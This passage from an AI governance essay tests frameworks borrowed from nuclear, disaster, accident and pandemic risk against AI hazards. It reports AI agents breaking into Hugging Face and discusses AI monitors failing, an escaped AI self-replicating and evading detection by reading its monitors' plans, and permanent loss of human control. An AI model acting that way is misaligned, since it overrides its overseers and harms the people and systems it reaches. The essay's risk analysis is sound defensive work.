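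Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), for three reasons:

- AI is useful for far more things. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of splitting the atom has been weapons, while most uses of AI are likely to be commercial or to involve no weapons.
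- Governments cannot keep people away from AI as easily. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and countries that control these materials can refuse to share them. AI needs chips, which smugglers have already taken to China in large numbers, and other countries may learn to make their own.
- The strategic value of AI increases gradually. Even one primitive nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but a primitive AI model does not.

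They would prefer to work through existing bodies and standards, using models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that imperfect controls can still be worth having. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite nuclear controls, but many other countries did not. Advanced chips are also unusually easy to control for now, since one Taiwanese company dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company. Barnett and Scher want to use this opportunity for their off switch.

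The reply is reasonable for chips but weak for finished models, because a thief can copy a stolen model and give it to everyone. Stealing enough uranium for one bomb yields only one bomb, so a control system that leaks slightly might work for uranium and fail completely for model weights.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. Supporters of controls could therefore defend them as a way to gain time, but they would then need to explain how governments should use it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a permanent system of control is possible, and the objection about theft is a reason to think it is not, at least once dangerous models exist.

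Horowitz and Kahn object to rules about who may have a technology, not to methods of operating it safely, so their objections don't apply to the five levels of reactor safety. Their claim that AI is not a weapon also doesn't address harm that AI causes without anyone using it as a weapon, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Accidents as a normal cost

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents, which he called "normal accidents". Their parts interact in ways that nobody expects, and trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device makes the system more complicated.

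Jackson applies the theory to competition between countries. He compares developing the best AI to a sprint, and collecting its benefits, net of the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, to a marathon. The country that develops the best AI can still benefit less in the long run. For example, if AI adds 3% a year to one country's economy but incidents cost it 1.5% a year, that economy will be about 35% larger after 20 years. If a more careful country gains 2.5% and loses 0.5%, its economy will be about 49% larger.

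Perrow's theory fits networks of AI agents, which can react to one another faster than people can follow. It also explains why using one AI system to monitor another is risky, because the monitor is one more part that can behave unexpectedly.

But the marathon continues only if every accident is survivable. In his 1984 book, Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their worst accidents would be too terrible to live with. Jackson's argument is a good reason to prepare for frequent, moderate AI incidents, but if an accident could permanently end human control, Perrow's theory supports not building the system.

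### Disaster management

Emergency managers usually divide their work into a cycle of mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery. They use "mitigation" in yet another sense, to mean lasting measures, such as flood walls, that reduce the damage from future disasters. The cycle resembles the one for hacked computers, and its best feature is that preparedness is a separate phase, which makes lead times harder to forget.

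The cycle assumes that another disaster will happen and will resemble the last one. After a flood, a town can raise its walls above the highest water level and expect them to be useful for decades. But after an AI incident, the next one may happen before investigators have finished, and it may involve a much more capable model. A permanent loss of control would end the cycle at the response phase, because people could no longer choose how to recover.

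Disaster researchers also divide a risk into three parts. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, apply this division to AI:

- Hazard is the source of the harm, including how likely and how severe it is.
- Exposure is the people or things it could affect.
- Vulnerability is how easily it would harm them.

Risk exists only when hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present. Governments cannot stop a volcano from erupting, but they can refuse permission to build nearby, which reduces exposure, or provide shelters and evacuation plans, which reduces vulnerability.

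The division can reveal risks that people would otherwise underestimate. If an AI system misdiagnoses 1% of 1,000 patients and this harms half of them, five people are harmed. A system that recommends videos can harm more people, even though it seems much less dangerous. If it has 100 million users, pushes one in 10,000 of them towards compulsive use, and harms a tenth of those affected, it harms 1,000 people, though each probably suffers less. Zanotti and colleagues regard recommendation systems as risky mainly because of their high exposure, and robots that care for old people or teach children as risky mainly because of their users' vulnerability.

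They also point out that people can't reduce a hazard they haven't specified. A general-purpose model could fail in many ways, including some its developers never imagined. But a government could keep such models out of medical diagnosis, or a company could limit the number of early users, without knowing exactly what might go wrong. Zanotti and colleagues concede that small trials would miss some risks.

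Exposure should mean everyone the system could harm, not only its users, because a model that helps one terrorist release a virus exposes the whole world.

Vulnerability needs an even bigger correction when the hazard reacts to defenses. Suppose that 90 of a region's 100 hospitals have protected their computers and power supplies. A flood that strikes one hospital at random has a 10% chance of hitting an unprotected one, so the protection has reduced the danger from floods by 90%. An attacker who can find out which hospitals are unprotected will choose one of those every time, so the protection hasn't reduced the danger from this attacker at all. Real attackers know less, so the benefit would probably be somewhere between zero and 90%, but average vulnerability is still a poor measure of the danger from an opponent who chooses the target.

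### Delay, detect, defend

Of the schemes here, only the pandemic one treats delay as a separate class. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Esvelt warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to find the information needed to start a pandemic alone. He wants governments to delay the development and misuse of pandemic viruses while they build systems that can reliably detect threats and prevent nearly all infections.

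For example, governments could delay attacks by having companies screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks by looking for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater, and defend essential workers with good protective equipment. They would have to start all three at the same time because, as with Toner's adaptation buffer, delay helps only if people build defences in the meantime.

The scheme suits AI misuse well because both problems involve a dangerous ability that more and more people gain and nobody can withdraw. A virus also copies itself, so it is a better model for an escaped AI system than a flood or a car crash.

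Of the categories used for other hazards, detection fits AI least well. Suppose that infections with a new virus double every four days and that monitors notice it when 1,000 people have caught it. Without countermeasures, infections would reach about a million after another ten doublings, or 40 days. If an AI system could double its copies every hour and find enough computers to run them, it would go from 1,000 copies to about a million in ten hours. Viruses evolve, but an AI system might deliberately evade detection by reading the monitors' plans and avoiding the computers they check.

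Good detection can make up for some weakness in defence against a virus, because people have weeks to put on masks and stay at home. A fast AI system would not leave that much time, so detection cannot make up for weak defences against it, and more of the effort should go into delaying such systems and into defences that are always on.

### What to borrow and what to leave

The table gives rough answers to the five tests for each danger. The first row combines misuse and loss of control.

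| Danger and classification | Does it react? | Do layers fail independently? | Is there warning? | Can society survive and learn? | Does the source persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI misuse or loss of control** | Yes | Often not | Months, or none | Perhaps not | Yes, if copies remain |
| Climate change: four responses | No | Mostly | Decades | Mostly | Yes, for centuries |
| Injuries: Haddon's matrix and countermeasures | Rarely | Mostly | Seconds or less | Yes | Usually not |
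| Reactor accidents: five levels | No | Intended, but not at Fukushima | Minutes to days | Yes | Yes, but it weakens |
| Nuclear weapons: non-proliferation | Yes | Partly | Often years | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Complex systems: normal accidents | No | No | Little | Usually | Varies |
| Natural disasters: the cycle; hazard, exposure and vulnerability | No | Partly | None to days | Yes | It may return |
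| Pandemics: delay, detect, defend | Slowly, by evolving; attackers can adapt | Partly | Weeks | Usually | Yes |

Non-proliferation resembles AI in more columns than most of the others, but it relies mainly on controlling a scarce material, which does not work for something people can copy. The five tests are more useful for identifying bad comparisons than for proving that a comparison is good.

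Planners can apply several parts of these classifications to AI unchanged: the distinction between contained and released technologies, the preference for passive protection, Haddon's ten countermeasures as a checklist, a separate phase for preparedness, and the practice of delaying only while building defences.

Other classifications need changes to fit AI. Haddon's matrix needs starting dates and a mark on every cell the AI system could reach. Someone has to check what the five nuclear levels have in common, preferably someone trying to defeat them. Exposure has to cover everyone a system could harm, and timeliness has to be split into two scores.

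The parts of these classifications that mislead for AI all assume either that people can recover from a failure or that the hazard doesn't work against them. Carbon removal implies that people can recall what they have released, and the disaster cycle implies that recovery always follows response. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers, or averaging vulnerability across targets, makes sense for storms and broken valves. Both calculations could be far too optimistic for an AI system that works against its operators, and the error would be largest for failures from which nobody recovers.
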